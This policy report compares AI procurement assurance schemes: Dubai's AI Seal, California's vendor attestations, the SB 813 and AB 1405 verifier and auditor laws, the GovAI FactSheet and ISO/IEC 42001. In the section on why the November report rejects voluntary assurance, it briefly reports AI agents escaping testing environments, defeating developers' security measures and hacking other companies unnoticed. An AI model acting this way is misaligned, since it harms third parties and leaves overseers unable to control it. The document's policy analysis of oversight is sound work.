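Suppose two companies offer software for deciding housing-benefit claims. One has 200 AI engineers, a dozen government partnerships and a model it has barely tested. The other has a single client and 12 engineers, four of whom work only on finding errors. The first company would almost certainly get the higher tier because it does better on staff, projects and partnerships. An official who took the tier as a safety rating would choose the barely tested model.

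Such a ranking puts small companies at a disadvantage, and nearly three quarters of Dubai's AI companies are startups or small and medium-sized businesses, according to a DCAI report described by the Dubai Media Office. The criteria also favour companies that already work for the government, because public partnerships count towards the seal and the seal can lead to more of them. A newcomer can still qualify on its other work, but the ranking is likely to keep established suppliers near the top.

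### Official claims about safety

Dubai's officials describe the seal as more than a measure of business activity. In April 2025, the Dubai Media Office said the seal identified companies with "the highest standards of quality, security, and responsible use". In October, Khalfan Belhoul, who heads the foundation that oversees DCAI, said using companies that hold the seal would help ensure that government systems met the highest standards of quality, security and technical governance.

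Companies have repeated this claim. In statements published by the Dubai Media Office, an e& executive said that the top tier validated the company's "rigorous AI standards", and the chief executive of InnovaSense called the seal the gold standard for ethical AI. X0PA AI, whose Tier E seal is the lowest of the six tiers, said that it had joined a select group of companies recognised for meeting rigorous governance and security standards.

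One of the published criteria gives these claims some support. The Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence (DCAI) lists five criteria in the website summary that promises priority access, and the last is "data security, transparency, and accountability standards". This criterion is missing from the lists that officials published in January, April and October 2025. The summary doesn't specify which standards count, what evidence a company must provide or how good that evidence has to be. DCAI might audit an applicant's security or only ask whether the company has a security policy.

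The published criteria don't include any test of how an AI system behaves, such as how often it makes mistakes, whether it treats groups of people differently or how easily an attacker can manipulate it. DCAI also publishes no requirement that companies run such tests themselves. It may ask for more in private, but a buyer can't rely on a check without knowing what it involved.

The seal can show only that a company is licensed in Dubai, that DCAI has concluded it actually supplies AI, and that DCAI has formed a view of its economic importance. A department needs to know the first two before it signs a contract, but neither is evidence of the product's quality.

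Dubai also has a scheme aimed more directly at risk. In 2024 the Dubai International Financial Centre, a business district with its own data protection law, published a certification framework for autonomous systems that process personal data. Baker McKenzie describes the framework as separate from the AI Seal, so a company with the seal may not have met the framework's requirements.

### AI washing and search costs

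The best argument for the seal is that many products sold as AI contain little or none of it, which is known as AI washing. The National's *Dubai Finance Department urges government agencies to use companies with AI seals* gives two American examples. In 2025, the US Attorney's office in New York sued a startup founder whose shopping app supposedly ran on advanced AI, alleging that workers in the Philippines and Romania did the work. A year earlier, The Information had reported that Amazon's checkout-free grocery shops depended on thousands of contract workers in India, who regularly had to step in.

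DCAI's criteria are reasonably well suited to the first kind of case. A genuine AI company already has specialists and projects to list on the form, while a company that only pretends to use AI would have to hire people or lie. Spence's model requires this difference in cost.

The Amazon case is harder. Amazon employs many AI specialists and could easily show that it is an AI company, but a buyer couldn't learn from a company-wide seal how much of the work behind a given product was done by hand. DCAI would have to examine the product to find that out.

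The seal can also save buyers time. Fintech News Middle East lists easier identification of suitable suppliers among the seal's benefits. Suppose 20 government entities are each considering the same ten suppliers, and checking one supplier's licence, staff and past projects takes two days. Separate checks would take 400 working days in total, whereas DCAI could check all ten suppliers once in 20. Each entity would still have to test the product it wanted to buy, but some may skip this step because officials have told them that the seal already covers quality and security.

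Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, told The National that Dubai was wise to bring order to a "noisy AI market", where sellers often rebrand basic automation as AI. But he warned that the seal would lose its value if certification became a box-ticking exercise, and said consistency would be key.

Companies could realistically exaggerate their AI work to meet these criteria. A company can give its data analysts a new job title and count them as AI specialists. It can also sign partnership agreements that lead to no work and list future projects that are still only plans. Careful assessors could detect this, but a centre with hundreds of applications and a mission to speed up the industry's growth may not check closely.

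Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of the scheme's results. The available figures count applications, and there is no public evidence on whether seal holders deliver better or safer systems than other companies, or whether any company changed its practices to qualify. A researcher could compare Dubai with an emirate that has no such rule, before and after the October 2025 instruction. The seal seems more likely to affect hiring than product faults, since a company that wants a higher tier has a reason to hire more AI staff in Dubai but no published reason to test its products more thoroughly.

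## California's vendor certifications and state-approved AI verifiers

In March 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told officials to design certifications for AI suppliers to sign when they seek state contracts. The plan doesn't provide for outside assessment. In September he signed two laws under which the state will recognise outside bodies that assess AI, but the laws don't connect these assessments to procurement.

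### What suppliers would sign

The State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26*, which Newsom signed on 30 March, gave the Department of General Services and the Department of Technology 120 days to recommend new certifications. A company seeking state business would use them to "attest to and explain" its policies and safeguards on:

- illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent
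- models that display harmful bias, or that lack the governance to reduce the risk of it
- violations of civil rights and liberties, including free speech, voting, and protection from unlawful discrimination, detention and surveillance

The order calls these certifications, but they are attestations, because the supplier vouches for itself. The order doesn't require an outside assessor or set a test method. For example, it doesn't define a measure of bias or an error rate at which a model fails. It also doesn't specify who reads the explanations or whether a company can lose the contract over a poor one. The departments were free to fill these gaps in their recommendations.

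Explaining a safeguard is more demanding than ticking a box. An official can compare explanations and question the vague ones, and a company with no policy on illegal images would at least have to write one. But a careless company can write a good explanation almost as easily as a careful company can, so the explanation doesn't meet Spence's condition for a signal that separates the two.

The order doesn't make the certifications compulsory either. They "may be incorporated" into state contracting where existing procurement law allows, so the state could require vendors to have them, favor vendors that do, or not use them at all.

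The departments had until 28 July 2026 to send their recommendations to the governor, and the order did not require them to publish anything. In September, StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) described California as "requiring" AI vendors to address bias, civil rights violations and harmful content, but the March order places no duty on any vendor. A duty would have to come from a tender or contract that includes the certification. In the preamble to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, dated 18 September, Newsom recalled the March order's aim of protecting civil rights and privacy in AI procurement but didn't mention any certification resulting from it.

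### When the state could suspend a supplier

The March order also gave the Government Operations Agency, which includes the Department of Technology, the same 120 days to recommend any changes needed to the rules on suspending contractors or declaring them ineligible. The aim was to stop the state from contracting with companies that a court has found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties.

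This ground is narrower than the attestation's list of subjects. A false statement to the state would not meet it unless a court had also found a violation of people's rights, and the ground would not apply to a company that settled a lawsuit before judgment. It doesn't mention illegal content, though some such cases would involve a violation of privacy.

Waiting for a court ruling protects companies from losing contracts over a mere accusation, but it weakens the threat of suspension. In the invented six-tender example used earlier, an unsafe firm saved 380,000 euros by faking compliance instead of improving. If a court eventually rules against one such firm in 50, and that firm then loses future contracts worth 450,000 euros, the expected loss is 9,000 euros, far too little to change the firm's decision. General fraud laws could add to the penalty for a false attestation, but someone would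 first have to discover that it was false.

Another part of the order, written while the Pentagon and Anthropic were in dispute, lets California keep buying from a company if the state's security chief finds that the federal government has improperly labelled it a supply-chain risk.

### How SB 813 approves verifiers

Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. It creates a category of AI auditor called an independent verification organization, which the Government Operations Agency designates as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems or models. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria and application requirements and to develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation. It sets no deadline for designating anyone.

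This is closest to accreditation, with the state as the accreditation body. A developer gets no state seal from the process, and the agency must state prominently on its website that publishing its criteria is not an endorsement of any AI system or model.

Under SB 813, each applicant proposes the benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use, and the agency decides whether the applicant qualifies. The bill doesn't define what makes an AI system safe, so two designated verifiers could test the same model in different ways and reach different conclusions. Common standards may still emerge, because the agency must convene working groups to help identify them and must report the findings to the legislature. The groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

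When writing its criteria, the agency must consider whether a verifier has enough technical expertise and is independent of the companies it assesses. A verifier may not depend on such a company for its operations or management, and the company may not control the verifier's conclusions. The company may pay the verifier at market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but a verifier may still hope that a favourable report will bring repeat business.

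The agency's procedures for suspending or ending a designation must cover conflicts of interest, poor record-keeping, cybersecurity lapses and material misrepresentations in audit reports. Each verifier must also report annually to the agency and the legislature, starting no sooner than a year after its designation. The report covers the verifier's methods and any changes to its governance or funding. It doesn't have to include assessment results, so officials might not learn from it which AI systems did badly.

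SB 813 expressly does not require a verifier's assessment for developing, deploying or operating AI in California. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework".

### The rewards that SB 813 lost

Earlier versions of SB 813 gave developers much stronger reasons to seek certification voluntarily. In spring 2025, the bill offered immunity from civil lawsuits over harm caused by an AI model or application if a private body designated by the attorney general had certified it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). Immunity would have been valuable even to a developer with no interest in state contracts. But it would also have given developers more reason to fake compliance, and people harmed by a wrongly certified system could have lost their claim for compensation.

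The final law gives an audit much less weight. In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Failing to meet a standard under the law does not by itself make a company liable. A developer could use the audit to argue that it was careful, but if the audit report listed a fault that the developer then ignored, the injured person's lawyers would want to see the report. A developer that expects a bad report may therefore prefer not to commission an audit.

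Another version, described in a California Assembly analysis, would have created a state commission to publish two levels of standards, one for systems that met California's legal requirements and a higher one for systems that substantially exceeded them. The higher level would have given developers some reason to go beyond the legal minimum, which a single threshold does not. The final law includes neither the commission nor the two levels.

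### The auditor registry under AB 1405

AB 1405, which Newsom signed on the same day, regulates AI auditors. The final text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the Government Operations Agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Such an audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

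One relevant law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) to publish a safety framework and comply with it. An auditor could inspect the company to check whether it complies. But a test of how often a model gives dangerous advice may not count as a covered audit if no state law requires the company to control that behaviour.

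Registering is much easier than winning designation under SB 813 is likely to be. An auditor pays a fee and supplies:

- its business name and contact details
- the California laws under which it conducts audits
- any certifications or accreditations it holds
- a description of itself and its services in no more than 500 words
- its standard operating procedure, including the standards it applies and the basis for any claims about accuracy

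AB 1405 does not require the agency to test an auditor's competence before issuing a registration number. The auditor must display the number in its advertising, and some customers will probably take it for a mark of approval, although the registry will carry a notice that the state does not endorse the auditors listed.

The independence rules are more detailed than those in SB 813. Auditors may not assess their own work, or a company in which they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They also may not staff an audit with anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the company for the matter under review. People working on an audit may not seek or accept a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version of the bill also banned such jobs for 12 months afterward. Under the final text, an auditor can accept one the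 day after finishing, so the hope of a job could influence the findings. Licensed accountants instead follow their own profession's independence rules.

The auditor must give the company a report on what the auditor examined and found, how to fix each fault where appropriate, and whether the company follows its own safety rules. The report must also describe anything within the audit's scope that the auditor did not assess, and any important gaps in the auditor's access. Knowing about those gaps could be very useful to a buyer, because a clean result means little if the auditor saw only documents chosen by the company. But AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish the report or send it to the state.

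Anyone will be able to report misconduct by a registered auditor, and auditors may not retaliate against employees who do. The agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

Business groups thought the registry came too early. At a hearing on an earlier draft, Citizen Portal reported, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because AI auditing lacked objective standards, and warned that a registry without them would encourage audits of questionable quality. The final text only partly addresses this objection. It directs auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and some may not exist yet. But an official list of auditors and their methods would make it easier to identify those doing poor work, and the later start gives standards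 bodies more time.

### No link to state contracts

Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 gives companies that undergo an assessment any advantage in state procurement, or refers to the attestations planned in March. Procurement comes up only in the legislature's summaries of existing law, which mention an inventory of high-risk automated systems that state agencies use or propose to buy.

A state department could ask for a verifier's report in a tender, since neither law forbids it. The department would need a separate basis in procurement law for doing so, and it couldn't present the report as a state endorsement of the product. Until a public buyer asks for such a report, a supplier's only reasons to use a verifier are the modest help it may give in a lawsuit and whatever private customers will pay for verification.

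### A benefits chatbot

Suppose a vendor offers California a chatbot that answers residents' questions about public benefits. This is a realistic purchase because the state already has AskCA, an AI assistant that helps people navigate government services. The statements below are invented, but they cover the subjects listed in the March order.

| Subject | What the vendor signs | What a verifier could check |
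|---|---|---|
| Illegal content | Company policy forbids sexual images of children, and a filter blocks requests for them | Whether the filter is on in the state's version, who can turn it off, and how it handles reworded requests |
| Harmful bias | The company tests for bias before each release, and a senior manager reviews the results | The test records, and error rates for different groups of residents on questions the vendor has never seen |
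| Civil liberties | The company does not use conversations to track residents | How long the system keeps conversations, who has opened them, and where copies go |

All of the vendor's statements could be true of a bad product. Suppose a verifier asks the chatbot 2,000 questions about eligibility in English and the same 2,000 in Spanish. The chatbot gets 80 wrong in English (4 percent) and 180 wrong in Spanish (9 percent). If residents ask 100,000 questions a year in Spanish, they get 5,000 more wrong answers than they would at the English rate. The vendor may have tested for bias only among English speakers and signed its statement honestly, unaware of the problem. A short demonstration probably would not reveal it to the state either.

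The verifier could also catch a false statement. If the vendor turned off its bias tests six months ago to save money, the test records would show the gap, but the signature would not. The AI FactSheet that some American local governments ask vendors to fill in also depends on self-reporting.

Some of the commitments a vendor signs are hard to verify. The March order lists "human autonomy" among the liberties that vendors should protect, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a benefits chatbot respects it. A verifier can examine a vendor's current surveillance practices but cannot know what the vendor will do with the chatbot's conversations next year. A signed promise has some value in these cases because the state could write it into the contract and hold the vendor to it.

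SB 813 gives verifiers no right to demand records or a copy of the model, so a vendor could limit them to testing a public version of the chatbot. A tender would therefore need to specify which version is tested, which records the verifier may see and which changes would require a new assessment.

### Faster deadlines and a call for compulsion

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, in which he moved up the agency's deadlines and asked for advice on making verification mandatory.

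| Step | Date in the law | Date in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and procedures for verifiers | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Registry of AI auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Ban on unregistered auditors | 1 January 2029 | not changed |

If the agency meets these dates, the registry will open 13 months before auditors must register. Careful auditors may register early to attract customers, while the rest can operate unregistered until 2029.

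The order also gave the agency until 16 November 2026 to advise on the feasibility and likely effect of several changes to the state's AI safety laws. One would place designated verifiers inside the laboratories of all large frontier developers to carry out periodic audits. Another would require independent verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that these companies must already file. Newsom also asked about a "kill switch" for frontier models that a verifier would check continually.

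The state published the resulting report on 18 November. The agency wrote it in consultation with the state's Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, and that companies undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. The state would also gain the power to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors.

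### Why the report rejects voluntary assurance

The case for compulsion starts from dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped their testing environments and exploited weaknesses in other organisations' systems. Executive Order N-9-26 describes AI agents that defeated their developers' security measures and hacked other companies, in some instances for months without anyone noticing. A developer unaware of what its own systems were doing could sign a false attestation in good faith.

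The report also objects to companies setting the standards by which others judge them. Newsom made the same point when he released the report, comparing federal policy to letting a fox guard a henhouse. SB 813 doesn't fully solve this, because a developer that dislikes a verifier's methods can choose another verifier or go without one.

Even an honest verifier has reasons to go easy on AI companies. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters article republished by Lost Coast Outpost, quotes this remark and describes two of the report's proposals. The state would license verifiers and revoke the licences of those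 that lost their independence or lacked expertise, and it would consider assigning verifiers to companies itself.

The incidents are good evidence that developers' own safeguards have failed, but weaker evidence that outside verifiers would have prevented the failures. A verifier who visits once a year could easily miss an attack that the company's staff overlooked for months. The incidents better support the report's call for testing at every stage and the idea of placing verifiers on site.

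Mandatory assessment has a clearer advantage in coverage, because a developer that expects a bad result can decline a voluntary one. A developer that ignores a legal requirement could also put all of its California business at risk, rather than only the revenue from government sales that it risks by ignoring a procurement seal.

If verifiers are lenient, though, requiring verification by law would mostly lead more companies to comply only on paper. The proposals to license and assign verifiers therefore matter at least as much as the proposal to make verification compulsory.

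### Different rules in different states

Compulsory standards in one state could conflict with those in another. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires annual independent audits of major frontier developers, StateScoop reported. If California and other states adopt their own requirements, a developer might have to pay several auditors to examine the same model against different criteria. The developer would be paying for repeated paperwork, and a buyer comparing two products might find that they had passed very different tests.

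This is a reasonable objection to separate standards, but not to compulsory verification itself, because several states could accept the same audit. SB 813 requires the agency, where practicable, to align its criteria with existing audit standards and to accept reports prepared for substantially similar requirements elsewhere. The November report also recommends that California's standards refer to national and international ones. Some duplication could remain where requirements differ.

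Most of the report's proposals need legislation. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a research group, told MLex (2026) that the September laws were only a first step towards audit requirements, and predicted that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly with the legislature on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but his pledge as quoted in the Lost Coast Outpost article does not mention compulsory audits.

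California lawmakers introduced bills on independent oversight of frontier developers on the first day of the new session in December, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). The Great American AI Act, a draft federal law that its sponsors have released for discussion but not formally introduced, could block some of the proposed rules. For three years, it would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. California's conditions on its own purchases might survive such a law, since they would govern what the state buys and not how companies may develop models in general. In that case, the attestations planned in March, or a stricter version that required a verifier's report, could become one of the state's main ways to influence developers.

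## The AI FactSheet used by US local governments

The AI FactSheet is a form on which AI vendors describe their products to local governments in the United States. It comes from the GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies that the city of San José, California, founded in 2023. Nobody certifies the answers, so the FactSheet is not a seal. It covers far more technical detail than the attestations planned in California. A study of completed forms gives rare evidence of what vendors reveal when they want public contracts but can answer as vaguely as they like.

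### The form and the registry

San José's staff found companies hesitant to answer questions about privacy and data use in their products, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. Staff at other agencies had the same trouble, and about 50 agencies came to the coalition's first meeting. *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model* (Andrews, 2026) reports that the coalition now has more than 900 agencies and is becoming an independent non-profit. A small town has little influence over a software company by itself, but hundreds of agencies asking the same questions have more, and the company only has to write its answers once.

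The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* has 22 prompts, besides spaces for the names of the vendor and the system. (The study puts the number of questions at 23.) They include:

- what the system is for, and the conditions in which it works badly
- the data used to train and test it
- how the vendor measures performance, and the current results
- known biases, and any study of them by the vendor or an independent party
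- how an agency can report problems

All the FactSheet's questions are open-ended, so a vendor chooses its own measures and decides how much to write. The FactSheet sets no minimum accuracy, and each agency has to judge whether the answers are good enough.

The GovAI Coalition compares the form to the "nutrition facts" on food in *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024). The comparison overstates how standardized the form is, since food companies have to report the same quantities in the same units. Shen, Liu and colleagues argue in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) that policies modelled on nutrition labels have so far taken too little account of research on which disclosures work.

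An agency can require a FactSheet when it buys an AI system. The GovAI Coalition's model contract also obliges the vendor to supply one and keep it up to date. Vendors can submit a FactSheet without waiting for a tender, and it then goes into a registry where agencies look for products. An early coalition sign-up form, *General Vendor Information*, invited vendors to pledge to provide a FactSheet for every AI system they planned to sell to governments.

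Few vendors have taken part. The coalition aimed for 100 FactSheets by September 2024 and 200 by March 2025. In August 2025, when it had over 850 member agencies, the GovAI Coalition (2025) counted "50+". Some vendors may have given forms directly to an agency, but the shortfall suggests that most didn't expect a registry entry to win them much business.

### What 39 completed forms contained

A team including researchers at Carnegie Mellon University worked with the coalition to study 39 completed FactSheets, some public and some with restricted access. The team also conducted 20 hours of interviews with people from vendors and public agencies. FAccT, a leading conference on AI ethics, accepted the paper, and one of its authors summarised it in *New research*.

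Two team members independently scored the answers on four subjects: intended use and its limits, governance, training data, and evaluation. They used a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, and settled disagreements by discussion. A score of 1 means little or no useful information, 2 means some, and 3 means specific and substantial information.

Vendors did best on intended use, where 16 of the 39 forms got the top score. This is information a vendor would also put in a brochure. Most forms got the lowest score on governance, even though vendors only had to share something about their responsible AI strategy. Many vendors left the space blank, gave a broken link or wrote that the work was still in progress.

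The answers on training data and performance were just as thin:

| Score | Training data | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 forms; one vendor cited "proprietary methods" of collection | 21 forms; typically a claim of accuracy with no figure |
| 2 | 10 forms; one vendor trained its chatbot on public government webpages | 18 forms; one vendor gave a precision of 79.5 percent but no test method |
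| 3 | 7 forms; one vendor described how it sampled and anonymised users' text | None |

The performance column is based on the paper's detailed count of forms without results. That count differs by one from the 22 forms with the lowest evaluation score in the paper's overall summary, but the difference is unimportant.

One chatbot vendor reported "high accuracy based on internal validation tests and from current customer feedback". An official can't tell from this how often the chatbot is wrong, what questions the vendor tried or who judged the answers. Of the 21 forms with no results, 18 listed a performance measure, such as a transcription tool's word error rate, without a number.

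An accuracy figure alone isn't much better. Another vendor reported 90 percent accuracy in internal testing. If that meant 45 right answers out of 50, the true rate could plausibly be from about 79 to 96 percent. With 4,500 right out of 5,000, the range would shrink to about 89 to 91 percent. Both ranges assume the questions were typical of what residents ask, and neither would be of much use if the vendor picked easy ones. None of the vendors that reported results had used a public dataset, so a buyer could not repeat the test or compare two products on it.

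Vendors had a better example to follow in an earlier version of the form, the GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, which included a sample answer adapted from an IBM audio classifier. The sample gives the name of a public dataset, how much of it was set aside for testing and three performance figures. It also discloses that voice and music dominate the training data and that nobody has evaluated the resulting bias. But IBM had published that classifier for other developers to use, so it had less reason for secrecy than a startup whose only product is the system described on the form.

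These scores measure how much a reader can learn, not whether the answers are true or the products are good. A vendor with a score of 1 may have an excellent system, and the study did not look for errors or harm after purchase. The rubric wasn't designed for this form, so the team had to decide which answers counted towards each subject.

The sample is also small and consists of vendors that took part in a transparency project. Vendors that stayed away would probably have disclosed less, though some may not have needed the publicity. The study had no comparison group of similar vendors that weren't seeking public contracts, so it can't show whether the prospect of government business made these vendors more open.

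### Why vendors hold back

Interviewees often worried that vendors' answers would become public. The coalition had warned vendors that it might publish them, and American public records laws can let outsiders, including competitors, obtain what a company sends to a government. "Everything's FOIAed", said one vendor, referring to the Freedom of Information Act. The researchers found that these concerns weighed most on small firms with few legal or compliance staff.

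Vendors also feared that a detailed form would help rivals copy their products, because they saw their prompts, internal rules and ways of adapting a model as what set them apart.

Some vendors didn't have the information themselves. A company that builds its product on a model such as GPT-4 usually can't see what data the model's developer used or how it was licensed. Several interviewees suggested adding standard options for the most widely used models, which would at least save vendors from each having to describe the same model in their own words.

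These reasons explain the poor answers on training data better than they explain the missing test results. A vendor can publish an error rate without revealing how its product works, and can test the finished product without knowing what went into the underlying model. So some of the 21 vendors without results may have had no good tests, or had results they preferred not to publish. The study offers no way to distinguish them from vendors that had good results but saw no point in sharing them.

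Vendors had little reward for sharing information. They described the form mainly as a way to get exposure and stand out from competitors, and many filled it with the benefits of their products. When asked about performance, one reported a 70 to 90 percent cut in the time needed to write reports. That is useful to a buyer, but it doesn't show how many mistakes the reports contain.

### How agencies use the answers

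Officials differed in what they wanted to know. One was always thinking about training data because of the risks that AI poses to women and people of colour. Another said, "I don't care about the programming", and wanted to know how the product would solve the agency's problem. Vendors and officials acknowledged that agencies may lack the expertise to interpret very detailed answers, so more detailed forms would not help every buyer.

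Agencies often fall back on familiar certificates and audit reports, such as ISO certificates and SOC 2, an auditor's report on how a company protects the data it handles. Their advantage is that someone other than the vendor has done the checking, but they mostly cover the organisation's practices. A benefits chatbot can keep residents' data secure and still give them wrong answers, and the researchers found no comparable certification for bias, model behaviour or suitability for a particular task.

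This leaves agencies with outside evidence about security and mostly the vendor's own claims about everything else. A vendor that wants to reassure them may gain more by paying for another security audit than by testing its model for bias.

### Badges and other rewards

The researchers asked both groups what would make it more worthwhile to answer in full. They suggested preferred listing in a marketplace, faster contract processing and a system of badges. The coalition would score each FactSheet on the quality of its answers, and higher scores would earn higher badges with better rewards. Officials also heard about a possible "GovAI Stamp of Approval" and discussed what vendors should have to document to get it.

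The published findings don't include how many interviewees liked these ideas or which reward they preferred. Most vendors supported more rigorous evaluation, often because it would help good products stand out and prevent sales to agencies that the product didn't suit. One vendor said that sharing more had brought better opportunities in state and local government. This is mildly encouraging, but supporting rigour in an interview is easy, and no vendor in the sample had earned the top score for evaluation.

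A badge for full answers could also mislead buyers. Suppose one vendor reports that its chatbot is right 80 percent of the time, while another writes only "high accuracy" for a chatbot that is right 95 percent of the time. The first vendor deserves the better badge for disclosure, but an official who thought the badge measured quality would buy the worse product. If nobody checks the figures, a vendor can also raise its score by inventing them. The researchers advise the coalition not to base any quality certification on FactSheet answers alone.

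### The form as the start of a conversation

The researchers defend the FactSheet by arguing that it works better as a way to start a conversation than as an assessment. *New research* advises agencies not to expect everything at once, and to judge a form by whether it gives them enough to begin a serious discussion. It advises vendors to use the form to show that they are willing to share more later, not as a product brochure.

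Even a weak answer can help officials decide what to ask next. One vendor wrote that it managed bias through mandatory human review. An official could then ask who does the reviewing, how many cases each person handles in an hour and how often they overrule the system. One official recalled a vendor that gave an imperfect but honest answer because it trusted the agency not to use the form against it.

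This is sensible advice for an agency that already has a FactSheet, but it is less convincing as a plan for 900 agencies. Each would have to hold its own conversation with vendors, and the shared form was supposed to save them that work. Small towns may have nobody who knows what to ask. Vendors would also still fear public records laws, since they worry about any written communication with governments. They may prefer to answer by phone, which leaves the agency with less of a written record to hold them to. The study also didn't follow purchases from the first form to the final contract, so it couldn't measure how often a vague answer led to a better one.

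The researchers recommend combining the form with independent audits, pilots or system tests, because they don't expect conversation alone to be enough. They also suggest that governments tell each other about products they have already bought. The coalition planned to include such reports from agencies in its registry. These reports could be especially valuable because vendors can't write them and they can cover problems that appeared only after delivery.

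The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, wants states to require vendor fact sheets before awarding or renewing a contract. Governments are also getting more forms to choose from, such as the *AI Self-Reporting Addendum* (2026) from GovRAMP, which vets the security of cloud services for state and local governments.

A compulsory form would reach vendors that now opt out, but they could still give vague answers such as "high accuracy." More specific questions might help. New York City's law on automated hiring tools, for example, prescribes measures for bias audits such as the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If a tool selects 30 percent of one group and 50 percent of the most selected group, the ratio is 0.6, and a vendor can't state a commitment to fairness instead of reporting that number. The researchers suggest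 studying whether vendors respond better to requirements like these than to open questions.

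## ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and the record of similar management standards

Public agencies that doubt a vendor's own answers often rely on ISO certificates instead. In December 2023, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001, a certifiable management-system standard for organisations that develop, sell or use AI. It covers how an organisation assigns responsibility, assesses risk and corrects faults, not how well its products work. Its design comes from older standards on quality, pollution and workplace safety, and researchers have measured the effects of some of them.

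### What the standard requires

The requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 are in clauses 4 to 10, according to *The ISO/IEC 42001 Certification Requirements Explained* (2024), a guide from the American certifier Schellman. ISO's *Information technology* summarises them. The table shows how the main requirements apply to the vendor of a benefits chatbot.

| Requirement | What the vendor might do |
|---|---|
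| Scope | State that the system covers the chatbot and the team that builds it, but not the company's other software |
| Policy | Have senior managers approve a statement of the company's aims for responsible AI |
| Responsibilities | Name the manager who can stop a release |
| Risk assessment | List what could go wrong, such as wrong answers or leaked conversations, and rate each risk |
| Impact assessment | Work out what happens to a resident who misses a payment because of a wrong answer |
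| Controls | Choose safeguards, such as a test before each release, and justify leaving out any on the standard's own list |
| Internal audit | Have staff from another team check whether recent releases followed the procedure |
| Correction | Find out why someone skipped a test, and change the procedure so that it doesn't happen again |

The vendor must also keep records, ensure its staff are competent, and have senior managers review the whole system. In 2026 ISO/IEC 42001 also became a European standard, and the Slovenian edition, SIST's *Information technology* (2026), has the same main elements.

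Nothing in the table sets a maximum error rate. The chatbot in the California example was wrong more than twice as often in Spanish as in English. An impact assessment that ignored Spanish speakers would look incomplete to a good auditor, so the standard might well lead the vendor to find the gap. But the vendor decides how much risk is acceptable. It could record the gap, judge it tolerable for now, put a manager in charge of it and probably still get the certificate.

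### How a company gets and keeps the certificate

1. An accreditation body checks the certifier against ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for certifying management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds rules for AI.
2. The certifier and the company agree on the scope, and the certifier calculates how much time the audit needs.
3. In the first stage of the audit, the certifier reads the company's documents and judges whether it is ready for the second.
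4. In the second stage, auditors interview staff and examine records to see whether the company does what its documents describe.
5. Someone at the certifier who did not take part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate.
6. The certifier returns every year for a surveillance audit, and after three years the company must renew.

ISO/IEC 42006, which specifies what auditors of AI management systems must know, is newer than ISO/IEC 42001, the standard it supports. ISO (2025) published it in July 2025 because auditors need specialised knowledge to judge how a company handles matters such as data quality and transparency. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), the British edition, explains that certifying AI management was a new market that needed its own competence criteria. Before July 2025, no international standard specified what these auditors had to know about AI, though they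 may still have been excellent.

According to the contents list published by ISO, the rules also cover conflicts of interest, remote audits, complaints, and suspending a certificate or narrowing its scope. The longest annexes are about audit time and include worked examples. Rules on audit time matter because a certifier that could choose any length would be tempted to win customers by offering short audits.

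Even a long audit only looks at samples. If one of a company's 25 offices ignores the procedures and a certifier visits 5 at random, the chance of visiting that office is one in five. The same goes for reading 5 of 25 release files. A developer that updates its model every month releases about a dozen versions between annual visits, so auditors can't look closely at each one.

### What a certificate covers and who holds one

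A certificate can cover much less than the whole company. Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023*, a listing for the business-software company's certificate, names the Salesforce AI Platform, Agentforce and Slack AI. The title doesn't mention Tableau, a data-analysis product with AI features that Salesforce also owns, so a department buying Tableau would have to read the certificate itself to see whether it applies. Another version from Salesforce adds an item called GIA2H, which few buyers could identify without asking. Salesforce also lists the infrastructure the document relates to, including Hyperforce on Amazon's cloud, so whether a product is covered could also depend on where it is hosted.

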